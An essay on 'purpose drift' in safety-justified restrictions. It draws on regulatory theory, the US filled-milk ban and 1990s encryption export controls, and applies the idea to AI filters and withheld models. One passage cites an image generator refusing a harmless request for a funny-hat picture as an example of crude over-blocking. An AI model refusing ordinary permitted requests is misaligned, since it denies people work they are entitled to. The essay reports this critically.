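# Purpose drift in safety-framed restrictions on AI capabilities

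## What purpose drift is and how it happens

Purpose drift occurs when a restriction introduced to protect people from harm comes to serve a different aim, such as keeping a firm's rivals out of a market or giving a government something to bargain with. Its defenders continue to cite the original harm. The restriction may be a statute, a licensing rule, a company policy or filtering software. Purpose drift has become a practical concern in artificial intelligence because governments and developers both restrict what AI systems can do and who can have them, usually citing safety or security. The United States requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips, and developers withhold some models from the public and put filters on others.

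Purpose drift is easier to allege than to demonstrate, partly because the text of the restriction may never change. It can also be confused with three other things. The first is a pretext, a stated reason that was never the real one. If a legislature bans a product to please the product's competitors but cites public health, its aim has not drifted, because it was the same from the start. The second is mixed motives, where a protective aim and a self-interested aim are both present from the start. A company has mixed motives if it keeps its model private because it fears the model could help somebody build a weapon, and also because it would rather its rivals did not study the model. This becomes drift only if the protective aim falls away and the self-interested one keeps the restriction in place. The third is an openly authorised extension, which is a new decision. A legislature, court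 or company announces that a measure will now serve a further purpose, and defends that purpose on its own merits.

By the time someone complains, a restriction that was always a pretext can look identical to one whose purpose has drifted. They differ in what people believed when the restriction was adopted, and evidence of that is usually thin, so courts have had to devise tests for inferring purpose. The difference also affects the remedy. If the reasons were written down honestly at the outset, later critics can measure drift against them. Written reasons help much less against a pretext, because the people with the hidden aim also write the reasons.

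### Function creep, conversion and drift

Writers on surveillance have an older term, function creep, for the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one it was built for. Koops (2021) noted in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". On his account, people miss the change as it happens because it looks like more of the same, but it is a change in kind, so they can fairly object that it should have been debated first. Purpose drift is broader in that it covers export rules and withheld models as well as databases. It can also happen in full view if nobody is in a position to stop it.

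In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that the usual talk of function creep is misleading. Koops proposes regular assessments in which a system's operators have to argue that any change fits the system's purpose. Kornweitz answers that engineers build algorithmic systems for repurposing, so creep is normal for these systems, and that powerful interests decide which use counts as the proper one. Kornweitz gives the example of a partnership between the World Food Programme and Palantir, an American data-analytics and defence firm, to streamline the programme's logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government because the partnership made it look as though they might be supplying data to American agencies. According to the World Food Programme, Palantir had no access to the database of aid recipients. The workers had reason to be afraid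 even though no function had changed.

Kornweitz is right that an original purpose deserves no automatic respect. The same essay describes researchers who repurposed a medical risk-scoring system and so discovered that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white ones. Drift is somewhat easier to identify in restrictions, though, because somebody had to justify taking something away from people. That justification provides a baseline that a general-purpose database may lack.

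Political scientists use the word "drift" for something else. In *Drift and conversion*, Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) apply it to rules that stay in place while changing circumstances alter their effects. Their example is the US minimum wage, which is not indexed to inflation and so loses value every year that Congress does not raise it. They use "conversion" for cases where political actors redirect existing rules toward purposes beyond the original intent. For example, Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade", but corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was in restraint of trade.

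Purpose drift, despite its name, is closer to conversion, because somebody usually redirects the restriction. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), also describe layering, in which reformers attach new rules to old ones. Openly authorised extensions often take that form. They predict that conversion will be common where enforcers have wide discretion over what a rule means and opponents have little power to block them. By that reasoning, conversion is likely in a private company's safety policy, since the same firm writes, interprets and enforces it.

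### Six routes

A rule's purpose can drift when its wording is broad. A legislator worried about one danger writes a rule that also covers related ones, because a narrow rule is easy to evade. Years later, an enforcer with a different problem finds that the rule already covers it, so nobody has to amend the law. The Sherman Act's "restraint of trade" worked this way. Mahoney and Thelen regard the ambiguity as permanent, since no drafter can foresee every situation and the people who enforce a rule are often not the people who designed it.

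Broad wording shows only that drift was possible, because breadth also has legitimate uses. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that legal systems often leave room for judgment on purpose, because people who know exactly where the limit is can go right up to it. A broad reading can also advance a rule's own goal. Mahoney and Thelen describe how officials and civil rights groups, working through the courts, turned a weak equal-employment provision of the 1964 Civil Rights Act into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

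People who believe in a regulation's purpose can form a coalition with people who profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), drawing on his time in government reviewing proposed regulations. He had expected industry to oppose costly rules, but some of its representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He named the pattern after laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close.

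The aim of a law can shift because the two groups care about different parts of it. As Yandle observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), bootleggers would never support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays. They want less competition and don't object to consumption. So the believers make the public case, while the beneficiaries work on the details, which determine what the law does. Yandle's best example is the American clean-air legislation of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning exhaust gas, even if the plant burned clean coal. Interests tied to high-sulphur eastern coal welcomed the rule, as did most environmental groups, but miners of cleaner western coal did not benefit. A rule won through such a bargain is also hard to undo, because the groups that secured it will defend it. The American ban on filled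 milk, which served dairy producers, is an earlier example.

The theory has a weakness as a way to detect purpose drift, because almost any rule makes somebody richer. Yandle himself wrote that once somebody explains the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere. When the US government closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl, timber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser, which owned timberland, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, up 81 per cent on the year before. The rule may still have helped the owls. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review of the theory by a regulatory economist, found the pattern in every administration, but the winning moral arguments differed greatly from one to the next. A rule deserves closer scrutiny when its justification changes but its beneficiaries don't, which is a more telling sign than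 the fact that somebody profits.

**Tools built to enforce one restriction can be reused for another.** Creating the means of enforcement is often the expensive and controversial part of a restriction. A second use costs little, and whoever proposes it can point that out. BT, a large British internet provider, built a filter called Cleanfeed to stop its customers from reaching images of child sexual abuse. Hardly anybody objected to that aim. In 2011, a group of film studios asked the High Court in London to order BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films. BT fought the application and lost. In 2014, Cartier and related luxury brands persuaded the court to extend website blocking to sites selling counterfeit goods, in order to protect trade marks.

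Each order, taken on its own, was an openly authorised extension, so it is doubtful that either was drift. BT opposed the first one in open court, and the judge published his reasons. He relied on a provision of copyright law that allows injunctions against service providers, and nobody claimed that blocking Newzbin2 would protect children. The 2014 order had a weaker legal basis, since trade mark law had no matching provision and the court relied on its general power to grant injunctions, but both sides argued that point openly too.

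The filtering system as a whole is more troubling. The public had accepted it for one exceptional harm, and within a few years British providers were blocking websites to protect the sale of watches. A series of individually reasonable decisions had created a general-purpose blocking system. By 2023, Anderljung and Hazell could mention the blocking of piracy sites in the same paragraph as the chemical weapons treaties, as a familiar example of how society limits capabilities. Each extension was argued for openly and honestly, but that didn't make the next one any harder to get. It would have been drift in the full sense if BT or the court had kept calling the filter a child-protection measure while using it against film piracy.

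**Use in bargaining.** If someone badly wants a restriction lifted, whoever can lift it can ask for something in return. Suppose a government fears military use of a technology and imposes an export control, which requires a licence to send the technology to a foreign country or person. A foreign government then offers trade concessions in return for relief. Officials now have reason to keep the control both to limit the military danger and to bargain for concessions. Bargaining also gives them a reason to tighten the rule before a negotiation and loosen it afterwards, even if the danger hasn't changed.

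Trading a restriction for another form of protection, such as a right of inspection or a matching limit on the other side, is compatible with the original aim. Drift is the better description when changes to the restriction are timed to the negotiations rather than to evidence about harm.

**Survival after the danger has passed.** A restriction stays in force because repeal takes effort, people adjust to the restriction, and some of them find that it suits them. Nobody needs to redirect it, and this form of purpose drift is the closest to drift in the political scientists' sense. Mahoney and Thelen give an example from Alan Jacobs's work on US Social Security, the public pension system. Franklin Roosevelt based it on workers' contributions to fend off populists, since that method of finance kept politicians from expanding the programme recklessly. The populist threat waned, but the contribution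 rule remained and decades later protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it, which its designers had not anticipated. Whether or not the new effect is welcome, it differs from the one that justified the rule, and nobody has to defend it on its merits unless the measure has a sunset clause, which ends the measure on a set date if nobody renews it.

**A widening idea of the harm.** This last route requires no self-interest. People whose job is to find a harm may begin to see it in milder cases once serious ones become rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies that tested this with students at Harvard. In the simplest, 21 students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second, in shades from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each dot was blue. About 50 per cent of the first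 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. That share stayed the same for one group. For the other, the researchers cut it in steps to 40, 28, 16 and finally 6 per cent, where it stayed from dot 351 to the end.

The first group judged the same shades the same way at the end as at the start, but the second group had begun to call dots blue that they would earlier have called not blue. The effect persisted when students were explicitly warned that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were told to be consistent, even with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students. It appeared whether the share of blue dots fell gradually or suddenly. When the researchers instead raised the share from 6 to 50 per cent, the students came to call fewer shades blue.

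Colour is a long way from policy, so the later studies used weightier material. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening; as the share from the threatening half fell from 50 to 6 per cent, milder faces began to count as threats. In the study nearest to regulation, 84 students played the part of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which a separate panel had already rated for ethicality. Unethical proposals made up a third of the total at first and about 4 per cent by the end. As they became scarce, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. (A typical ambiguous proposal: tell participants that a plant relieves itching, when in fact it causes it.)

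Levari and colleagues suggest that well-meaning agents in institutions may fail to recognise their own success for the same reason. This extrapolates from students who judged alone, in one sitting, without precedents or appeals, both of which an agency normally has. Rarity also doesn't always have the same effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the finding with a substantial body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people *miss* more targets when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, on identifying cancerous blood cells, notes that the direction can depend on whether people learn after each answer if they were right. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), point to later work in which the effect Levari and colleagues found appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which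 suggests it is not universal.

The point about feedback matters most for restrictions, because an official who refuses a licence rarely finds out whether the applicant was harmless, and a company whose filter blocks a question rarely finds out whether the question was. This looks more like the conditions in which the students' concepts widened than those in which searchers overlook things. The experiments therefore make this kind of widening plausible for AI restrictions, but they cannot show that it has happened in any particular safety team. A widened concept counts as purpose drift only when the restriction covers cases that the original evidence of harm does not justify restricting.

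### When restricting a capability is justified

Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting an AI capability is warranted when later measures are too weak, the potential harm is high, and a targeted way to intervene exists. They concede that such restrictions are a blunt tool, and that society usually does better to act later, by limiting the damage from misuse or punishing the culprit, because by then it knows more about what somebody did.

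Anderljung and Hazell's strongest example is toxins. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery system that normally penalised toxicity, reversed that setting and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It generated more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Nobody can rely on punishing a poisoner after the attack, so Anderljung and Hazell suggest putting such systems behind an interface that filters out highly toxic compounds, with an approval process for researchers who need them.

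They call the balance involved the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they summarise it as the product of two ratios:

- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the uses)

The Value Ratio multiplied by the Targetedness Ratio equals the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction. Suppose a model receives one dangerous request for every 1,000 useful ones, and the dangerous request does 500 times as much harm as a useful one does good. A filter blocks 90 per cent of the dangerous requests and, by mistake, 3 per cent of the useful ones. The Value Ratio is 0.5 and the Targetedness Ratio is 30, so the product is 15, which is a strong case for the filter. If the harm fell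 to a twentieth of what it was, perhaps because doctors had found an antidote, the product would be 0.75 and the same filter would destroy more value than it saved. The filter would also fail the test if it were applied to a subject where misuse does only ten times as much harm as ordinary use does good. With the other figures unchanged, the product would be 0.3.

The same restriction can therefore be right when somebody imposes it and wrong a few years later, even if its wording stays the same. In practice hardly anybody has the numbers to judge this, and Anderljung and Hazell admit that "misuse" is itself a contentious and political concept. They also argue that safeguards often work best when outsiders don't know the details, and sometimes when outsiders don't know they exist. This secrecy is sensible because it keeps attackers from getting around a filter, but it also makes drift harder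 to detect, because critics can't find out what the filter blocks.

### Four questions for any restriction

Motives are hard to prove and the ratios are hard to estimate. Four simpler questions are easier to answer because there is usually evidence for the answers.

The best source for a restriction's original purpose is a stated-purpose record, a dated document describing the harm the restriction is meant to prevent and the evidence for it. Without one, defenders can later supply a purpose that matches whatever the restriction now does.

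A poor fit between a restriction and its stated purpose can be a sign of drift. The scrubber rule fitted badly because it required the same equipment even at plants that burned clean coal. But a poor fit doesn't always mean drift, because filters are often crude. Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

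*Who gains?* The answer shows whose influence over the details to examine, though the spotted owl case is a reason not to read too much into it. Anthropic sells AI models itself, so this is an obvious question to ask about the classifiers (programs that detect requests on a restricted subject) it used to limit the help that Claude Fable 5 gives to people building other models.

One test for purpose drift is whether a restriction changes when the danger does. If the danger shrinks and the restriction stays, or if the restriction loosens after a deal while the danger is unchanged, the restriction probably depends on something other than the danger. The cause may be neglect rather than someone's interest, and telling the two apart requires finding out who, if anyone, resisted a review.

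## How an American ban on filled milk served dairy producers

Filled milk is skimmed milk with vegetable fat in place of the butterfat. In the early twentieth century, American manufacturers usually used coconut oil, which was cheaper than butterfat. They condensed the mixture and sold it in cans like those used for evaporated milk, and most buyers could not tell the two products apart. Filled milk was also cheaper, partly because the maker could sell the butterfat separately. SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the US Supreme Court, describes one brand, Milnut, as a formidable alternative to ordinary dairy products in hard times.

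In 1923 Congress passed the Filled Milk Act, which made it a crime to ship filled milk across state lines. The ban had no expiry date, and the penalty for breaking it was a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both. The act declares that filled milk is "an adulterated article of food, injurious to the public health" and that selling it is a fraud on the public. Congress exempted special infant foods that customers would not readily mistake for milk, if their makers supplied them only through doctors, druggists, hospitals and similar institutions.

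### Why people feared filled milk

Respectable science supported the health worry. Researchers had recently learned that some diseases, including a form of the eye disease xerophthalmia, come from the lack of a particular substance in the diet. McCollum (1918), a nutrition scientist at Johns Hopkins University, attributed this form of xerophthalmia to the lack of a substance, later called vitamin A, that is especially abundant in the fats of milk and egg yolk. Manufacturers of filled milk replaced the milk fat with coconut oil, which did not supply the vitamin. According to Renner's *Conservative Nutrition*, a history of nutritional thinking, experts soon ranked dairy products among the "protective foods" that industrial diets lacked.

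The fear was greatest for infants, because city families increasingly fed them cow's milk instead of breast milk, and spoiled or adulterated milk could kill them. Cohen (2017), in *Of Milk and the Constitution*, writes that milk needed regulation more urgently than any other food of the period. The congressional committees that studied filled milk concluded that children who drank it instead of whole milk would be undernourished and at risk of the diseases that result.

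The committees also had evidence of deception. The House report, which the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted, described shopkeepers telling customers that filled milk was "just as good as condensed, and much cheaper". Many shops charged the same for both, although filled milk cost them about three cents less per one-pound can. Surveys found that filled milk sold mostly in districts where people were poor or could not read English, and not at all in the better residential areas. Truthful labels did little to help parents who couldn't read them or people who ate ice cream made with filled milk.

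So the consumer-protection case was serious in 1923, but it did not fit the ban perfectly. The ban did not cover plain skimmed milk, which also lacks butterfat, or margarine made with vegetable fat, which lacked the same vitamins. A defender could answer that skimmed milk was harder to pass off as whole milk, and that nobody in 1923 had a good way to put the vitamins back.

### The dairy lobby and its earlier campaign

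Dairy producers had already fought another cheap substitute, margarine. Strong, in *A Post-Script to Carolene Products* (1988), traces their campaign from the 1870s, when margarine began to win customers from butter. Pennsylvania banned it in 1885, and Congress began taxing it the following year. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld a heavy federal tax on margarine coloured to look like butter. Strong regards this tax as equivalent to a ban because shoppers disliked white margarine.

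Filled milk was the next threat, and according to Strong, the dairy interests went back to the same legislatures and got what they asked for. Eleven states had banned or tightly controlled filled milk by the time Congress acted, and by 1938 about thirty-five prohibited its sale. The makers of condensed and evaporated whole milk gained most obviously, because the federal ban removed a cheaper rival from the national market. This was a coalition of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which dairy producers profited from the ban and nutrition scientists provided the public-interest argument for it.

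In *The True Story of Carolene Products*, the law professor Geoffrey Miller (1987) calls the Act "an utterly unprincipled example of special interest legislation" and the public-interest arguments for it "patently bogus". He argues that the ban destroyed a lawful industry and deprived working people of a cheap, nutritious food. He says it also harmed children by encouraging parents to feed babies a sweetened condensed milk that was 42 per cent sugar.

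Miller is convincing about who gained and who lost, but "bogus" is harder to accept for 1923, given what scientists then knew about butterfat. Cohen, who is also critical of the law, argues that Miller and other legal scholars treat milk as a stand-in for larger questions and overlook how deeply judges and officials believed in it as "nature's perfect food". If she is right, a legislator could have voted for the dairy lobby's bill and sincerely believed he was saving babies. Cohen also argues that racial bias was behind some of the campaigns for federal laws against dairy substitutes, which would add a motive that was neither protective nor commercial.

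### What the Supreme Court accepted in 1938

The Carolene Products Company of Illinois kept shipping Milnut, and federal prosecutors indicted it. According to the law professor Ilan Wurman, the company argued that the Act interfered unreasonably with its business and was intended to protect established milk producers. The trial judge dismissed the indictment on a demurrer, a plea that the charge fails in law even if every alleged fact is true. The government appealed, so *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938) reached the U.S. Supreme Court before any trial on whether Milnut harmed anyone.

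Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the Court, reversed the dismissal. He noted that the Court had upheld a similar Ohio ban nearly twenty years earlier, even on the assumption that the product was wholesome. Scientists had testified at congressional hearings, and later research had added to the evidence that butterfat mattered. The company objected that labelling laws already dealt with fraud and Congress had left margarine alone. Stone answered that the choice between a label and a ban belonged to the legislature, and that a legislature may attack one abuse without attacking every similar one.

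Congress had declared in the statute that filled milk was injurious and fraudulent, and the company's most interesting complaint was that this declaration stopped it from proving otherwise. Stone assumed, for the sake of argument, that a law barring all disproof would be unconstitutional. But he treated the declaration as no more binding than a committee report, a record of Congress's reasoning that helped judges review the law.

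Stone accepted that a company could challenge a law by proving that the facts behind it had ceased to exist, or that its own product was too different from the rest to justify the ban. But he said that judges should presume supporting facts even where Congress had recorded none, and could ask only "whether any state of facts either known or which could reasonably be assumed" supported the law. To win, the company had to show not just that Congress was probably wrong about filled milk, but that the matter wasn't even debatable, which it could not do given the state of vitamin research at the time.

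One reason for Stone's restraint was that the Court had spent decades striking down minimum-wage laws, limits on working hours and other economic regulation, before changing course in 1937. Strauss (2010), in *Is Carolene Products Obsolete?*, accepts that the Filled Milk Act looks like a favour to the condensed-milk industry but still defends the theory behind the decision. On this theory, democratic politics produces losers, and a manufacturer too weak politically to stop a hostile law cannot ask judges to overturn it. Judges should step in when the political process itself is broken, for instance because a law restricts voting or prejudice shuts out a minority. Stone raised that possibility in the opinion's fourth footnote, which later judges used to justify stricter tests.

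This is the best reply to Miller, who thinks the justices must have known what was really behind the Act. They may have known and still thought voters should deal with it. But many people who bought filled milk were badly placed to organise against the dairy lobby because, by the House committee's own account, they were poor or could not read English. Strong rejects the theory and sees no reason for courts to protect economic interests less than other rights.

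### The vitamins return and the ban stays

The company then removed the main health objection by adding fish liver oil, which contains vitamins A and D. The new product appears in the court record of *Carolene Products Co. v. Wallace* (1939) as "The New Vitamin A Milnut". The company also tried to address the charge of confusion. Blackman (2017), in *Constitutional Cans the New Carolene*, reproduces a 1938 can with a notice that it was not to be sold as evaporated milk. He suspects the notice was an attempt to avoid prosecution.

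The government prosecuted anyway. At trial the company offered to prove that food science had advanced since 1923 and that its enriched product was as nourishing as whole milk in the vitamins at issue. It was relying on Stone's 1938 opinion, which had left room to argue that the facts had changed. The trial court refused to hear the evidence.

In 1944 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The Court acknowledged that filled milk's lack of vitamins had been a major reason the Act passed, and it assumed for the purposes of the case that the enriched milk was wholesome and truthfully labelled. But Congress had also banned filled milk because shoppers could not distinguish it from evaporated milk. Adding vitamins did not solve that problem, and the Court held that it was enough on its own to sustain the ban.

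The Court insisted that Congress had not banned a product merely for competing with another, as it would if it kept cotton off the market to help rayon. But the effect on the company was much the same, because it still could not ship its milk after making it as nourishing as the product it imitated. The Court also gave some weight to Congress's inaction, observing that Congress had "left the statute in effect". Because the statute had no sunset clause, nobody in Congress had to say whether the ban was still worth having after manufacturers had restored the vitamins.

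Franklin Roosevelt pardoned the company's president, Charles Hauser. After a court upheld the second conviction, the company sold its product only in the states where it was made. In 1950 the company changed its name to Milnot.

### *Milnot v. Richardson*

The market undermined the second reason too. By the early 1970s, shops sold several imitation milks and creamers that looked and poured like milk. Some contained skimmed milk and vegetable oil, as Milnot did. Others combined vegetable oil and water with sodium caseinate, a powder made chiefly by treating skimmed milk with acid. Makers could ship these products anywhere in the country because federal officials classed them as imitation milk, but Milnot could not cross state lines because officials still classed it as filled milk.

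Milnot sued, and in *Milnot Company v. Richardson* (1972) the government replied that the Supreme Court had already settled the question twice and that the company should take its complaint to Congress. Judge Robert Morgan disagreed on both points. He cited a 1924 Supreme Court decision in saying that a law that depends on certain facts can become invalid when those facts change. At least six lawful products looked almost identical to milk or evaporated milk, so banning Milnot alone could not prevent confusion. He also thought the real danger of confusion had disappeared for both filled milk and imitation milk.

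Morgan accepted that confusion had justified the Act in 1944 and ruled only that enforcing it against Milnot no longer served any objective Congress had announced. He did not say that Congress had acted in bad faith. In a footnote, he added that eleven states had dropped their own bans, five by repeal and six through the courts, and that the dangers of cholesterol in animal fat had been almost unknown when Congress passed the Act.

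The government gave notice of an appeal, then withdrew it. As Strong recounts, the Food and Drug Administration announced in 1973 that it would stop enforcing the Act, and it issued interim labelling rules for filled milk instead. It agreed with a 1969 White House conference that foods should compete on their overall properties. State bans could still block sales, and in 1975 Milnot was in court against Arkansas, whose officials had refused to let it sell there (*Milnot Company v. Arkansas State Board of Health*).

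The federal ban ended in practice because a district judge ruled for one company and the government chose not to contest the ruling further. Congress never repealed the Act, and the declaration that filled milk injures the public is still in the U.S. Code. Miller overstates the change in writing that the 1938 decision has been overruled, since a district judge cannot overrule the Supreme Court. Strong learned that the ban had ended only when his wife saw cans labelled "filled milk" in their local supermarket. The manufacturer was Carnation, a national producer of evaporated whole milk.

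### Drift, or mixed motives from the first day?

From the start, dairy producers supported the Act because they wanted a competitor gone, while scientists and legislators had grounds to worry about children's diets. The science of the time makes it entirely plausible that supporters believed the health claim, and Miller's reading of that claim as a pretext would require showing that they didn't.

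Drift better describes what came later. Once the company could restore the vitamins, the health reason no longer applied to its product, but the ban still benefited its competitors. The House report had made the confusion argument before the Act passed, so the Court did not invent it to replace the health reason. But an argument first made alongside the fear of malnutrition now had to justify, on its own, a complete ban on a wholesome and truthfully labelled food. The labelling rules of 1973 suggest that a milder measure would have been enough, at least by then.

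This drift looks more like a law outlasting the danger it addressed than like dairy producers taking the law over. The producers supported the ban from the start, so they did not need to redirect it. Strong's history describes their part in getting the ban passed but no later fight in Congress to keep it, so Congress may have left it in place through neglect.

In 1938 the written findings gave the Court a reason to accept the ban without a trial. In 1944 they made the ban harder to challenge, because disproving one recorded reason still left the other. In 1972 Morgan used the same findings against the ban by comparing its announced objectives with what it did by then. The outcome depended mostly on whether a court was willing to look at current facts, which the company had been offering since the 1940s.

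## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

American controls on encryption exports changed purpose because officials found a new use for them, whereas the filled-milk ban outlived its health reason largely because Congress left it alone. The government had restricted encryption exports to protect its ability to read foreign communications. In the 1990s, it used the same restrictions to push companies toward products that American investigators could unlock.

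Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, dominated American cryptography policy until the 1970s. The best methods were secret, and their users were mostly soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers. The State Department therefore kept encryption on the U.S. Munitions List, along with weapons, and selling it abroad required the department's permission.

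The council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, had set up a committee to study the policy. After talking to senior officials, the committee concluded that the controls had two main purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since officials accepted that interception would eventually get harder and wanted more time. The other was to give the government "a tool for monitoring and influencing the commercial development of cryptography". These conversations took place in the 1990s, so they can't establish what officials intended decades earlier. But a tool for influencing what companies build can serve almost any aim, including ones unrelated to foreign intelligence.

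### The 40-bit limit

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who tries every key therefore has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many to try when the key is 56 bits long instead of 40.

In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all. Trying every 56-bit key at the same speed would have taken nearly 2,700 years.

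The limit for most encryption exports was a 40-bit key. In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could be exported under the Commerce Department's lighter rules. This was a concession, because such software had previously needed case-by-case approval. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment. Without a record of the limit's stated purpose, no one could later check whether 40 bits still served it.

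Americans could legally use encryption of any strength at home, but in practice the limit affected them too. American information-technology companies made about half their sales to foreign customers, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape, which made a popular web browser, limited its downloadable version to 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it. The boxed version offered 128-bit encryption, but far fewer Americans used it. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which domestic users could replace if they made the effort.

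The FBI told the committee that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products inside the United States. This side effect was useful to the FBI, which investigates domestic crime.

### From Clipper to key recovery

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device for new government voice equipment. Two government agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury, would each hold part of the key to every chip, an arrangement known as key escrow. The administration hoped private companies would adopt Clipper too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, industry objected strongly, above all to the government holding the keys.

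The Clinton administration tried again in July 1994 with a proposal, which opponents called Clipper II, for private companies to hold users' keys. In August 1995 it offered to ease export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if users' keys were held in escrow. This gave companies that had rejected Clipper a commercial reason to accept key escrow.

In 1996 officials began to say "key recovery" instead of "key escrow". The new name drew attention to a real benefit, which was that businesses could recover their data after losing a key. It also avoided a term that people had come to associate with government-held keys.

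That November President Clinton ordered the transfer of non-military encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Exporters stood to benefit, because Commerce had to decide within 120 days, courts could review its decisions, and the law required it to consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent. But Clinton's order exempted encryption from the provisions on foreign availability. He determined that exports might harm national security even if similar products were on sale abroad, and that courts could not examine the question without risking secrets. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, also gained an advisory role in licensing.

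### What exporters had to promise

The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency responsible for export licences, issued new rules that took effect on 30 December 1996. Its *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) removed the limit on key length for products with approved key recovery. Officials with legal authority had to be able to recover the plain text "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user".

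Companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery, but only if they committed to building or marketing products that had it. Each applicant submitted a two-year business plan for doing this. The bureau judged the plan on factors such as the scale of the company's key-recovery research and how soon it would name somebody to hold the keys. Permission lasted six months at a time, and renewal depended on whether the company had met the milestones in its plan.

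If two companies had the same 56-bit program and only one was willing to develop key recovery, only that company could export it under the new rule, although the NSA would have found messages encrypted with either copy equally hard to read. Because the condition concerned what a company would build next, the export licence gave the government leverage over future products.

The rule's permission to export was also set to expire on 31 December 1998. If officials did nothing, the stricter controls would return. This put the burden of seeking renewal on exporters, whereas an ordinary sunset clause puts it on whoever wants to keep a restriction.

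The administration was open about its interest in law enforcement. The Bureau of Export Administration named it in the rule alongside national security and foreign policy, and Clinton had mentioned the danger that international criminals posed to Americans at home as well as abroad. To that extent, the change was an openly authorised extension of the controls' purpose. Key recovery might also have helped intelligence agencies if foreign customers had accepted it.

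The domestic aim is harder to defend. No law required Americans to use recoverable encryption, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration chose export controls partly because it doubted it could change the rules on domestic use. It was using its power over foreign sales to pursue a domestic goal it did not expect to achieve directly. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen would call this conversion. The original aim remained, but it no longer explained the conditions attached to a licence.

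In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, openly told a Senate committee that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into encryption products sold in the United States. Vice President Al Gore later said that this was the FBI's view and that the administration's policy hadn't changed.

### The government's case

Officials argued that the NSA had stopped criminals and terrorists by intercepting their messages in time, and that strong encryption would have made this much harder. They accepted that a determined group could find unbreakable software, but thought that even criminals would at some point have to deal with banks or airlines. If those businesses used recoverable encryption, investigators could read at least some of the criminals' communications. Criminals had, after all, kept using telephones through decades of wiretapping because telephones were cheap and convenient.

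The telephone argument is a good one because it only requires making recoverable encryption the convenient default, not keeping strong encryption from everyone. The National Research Council agreed that export controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, because American software dominated the market and few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary programs. Foreign security products were easy to find but often poor, and one British product, according to its manual, allowed keys a single character long.

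Opponents replied that a drug cartel could write its own software, and that foreign customers were unlikely to choose a product that the American government could unlock. A 1997 survey counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. A group of cryptographers and computer scientists also warned that key recovery would make everybody less safe by creating a new way to steal data. Key recovery could therefore undermine the protection it was meant to provide, since a store of keys for the police is also a target for criminals and foreign spies.

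The economic complaints are harder to judge. A 1998 study predicted that the American economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, but the council's committee had been unable to estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100.

### How the controls came loose

The council's 1996 study was the most thorough outside review. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and they concluded that classified details were not essential to the debate. Their conclusion weakened the claim that outsiders would agree with the policy if they knew the secrets.

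The National Research Council sided only partly with industry. It recommended relaxing the export controls without abolishing them, and making products with 56-bit keys easy to export without requiring key recovery. Seven months later, the administration adopted the 56-bit level but made key recovery a condition of export.

The committee was also too optimistic about 56-bit keys, which it expected to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. By July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had shown that it could break one for less than $250,000.

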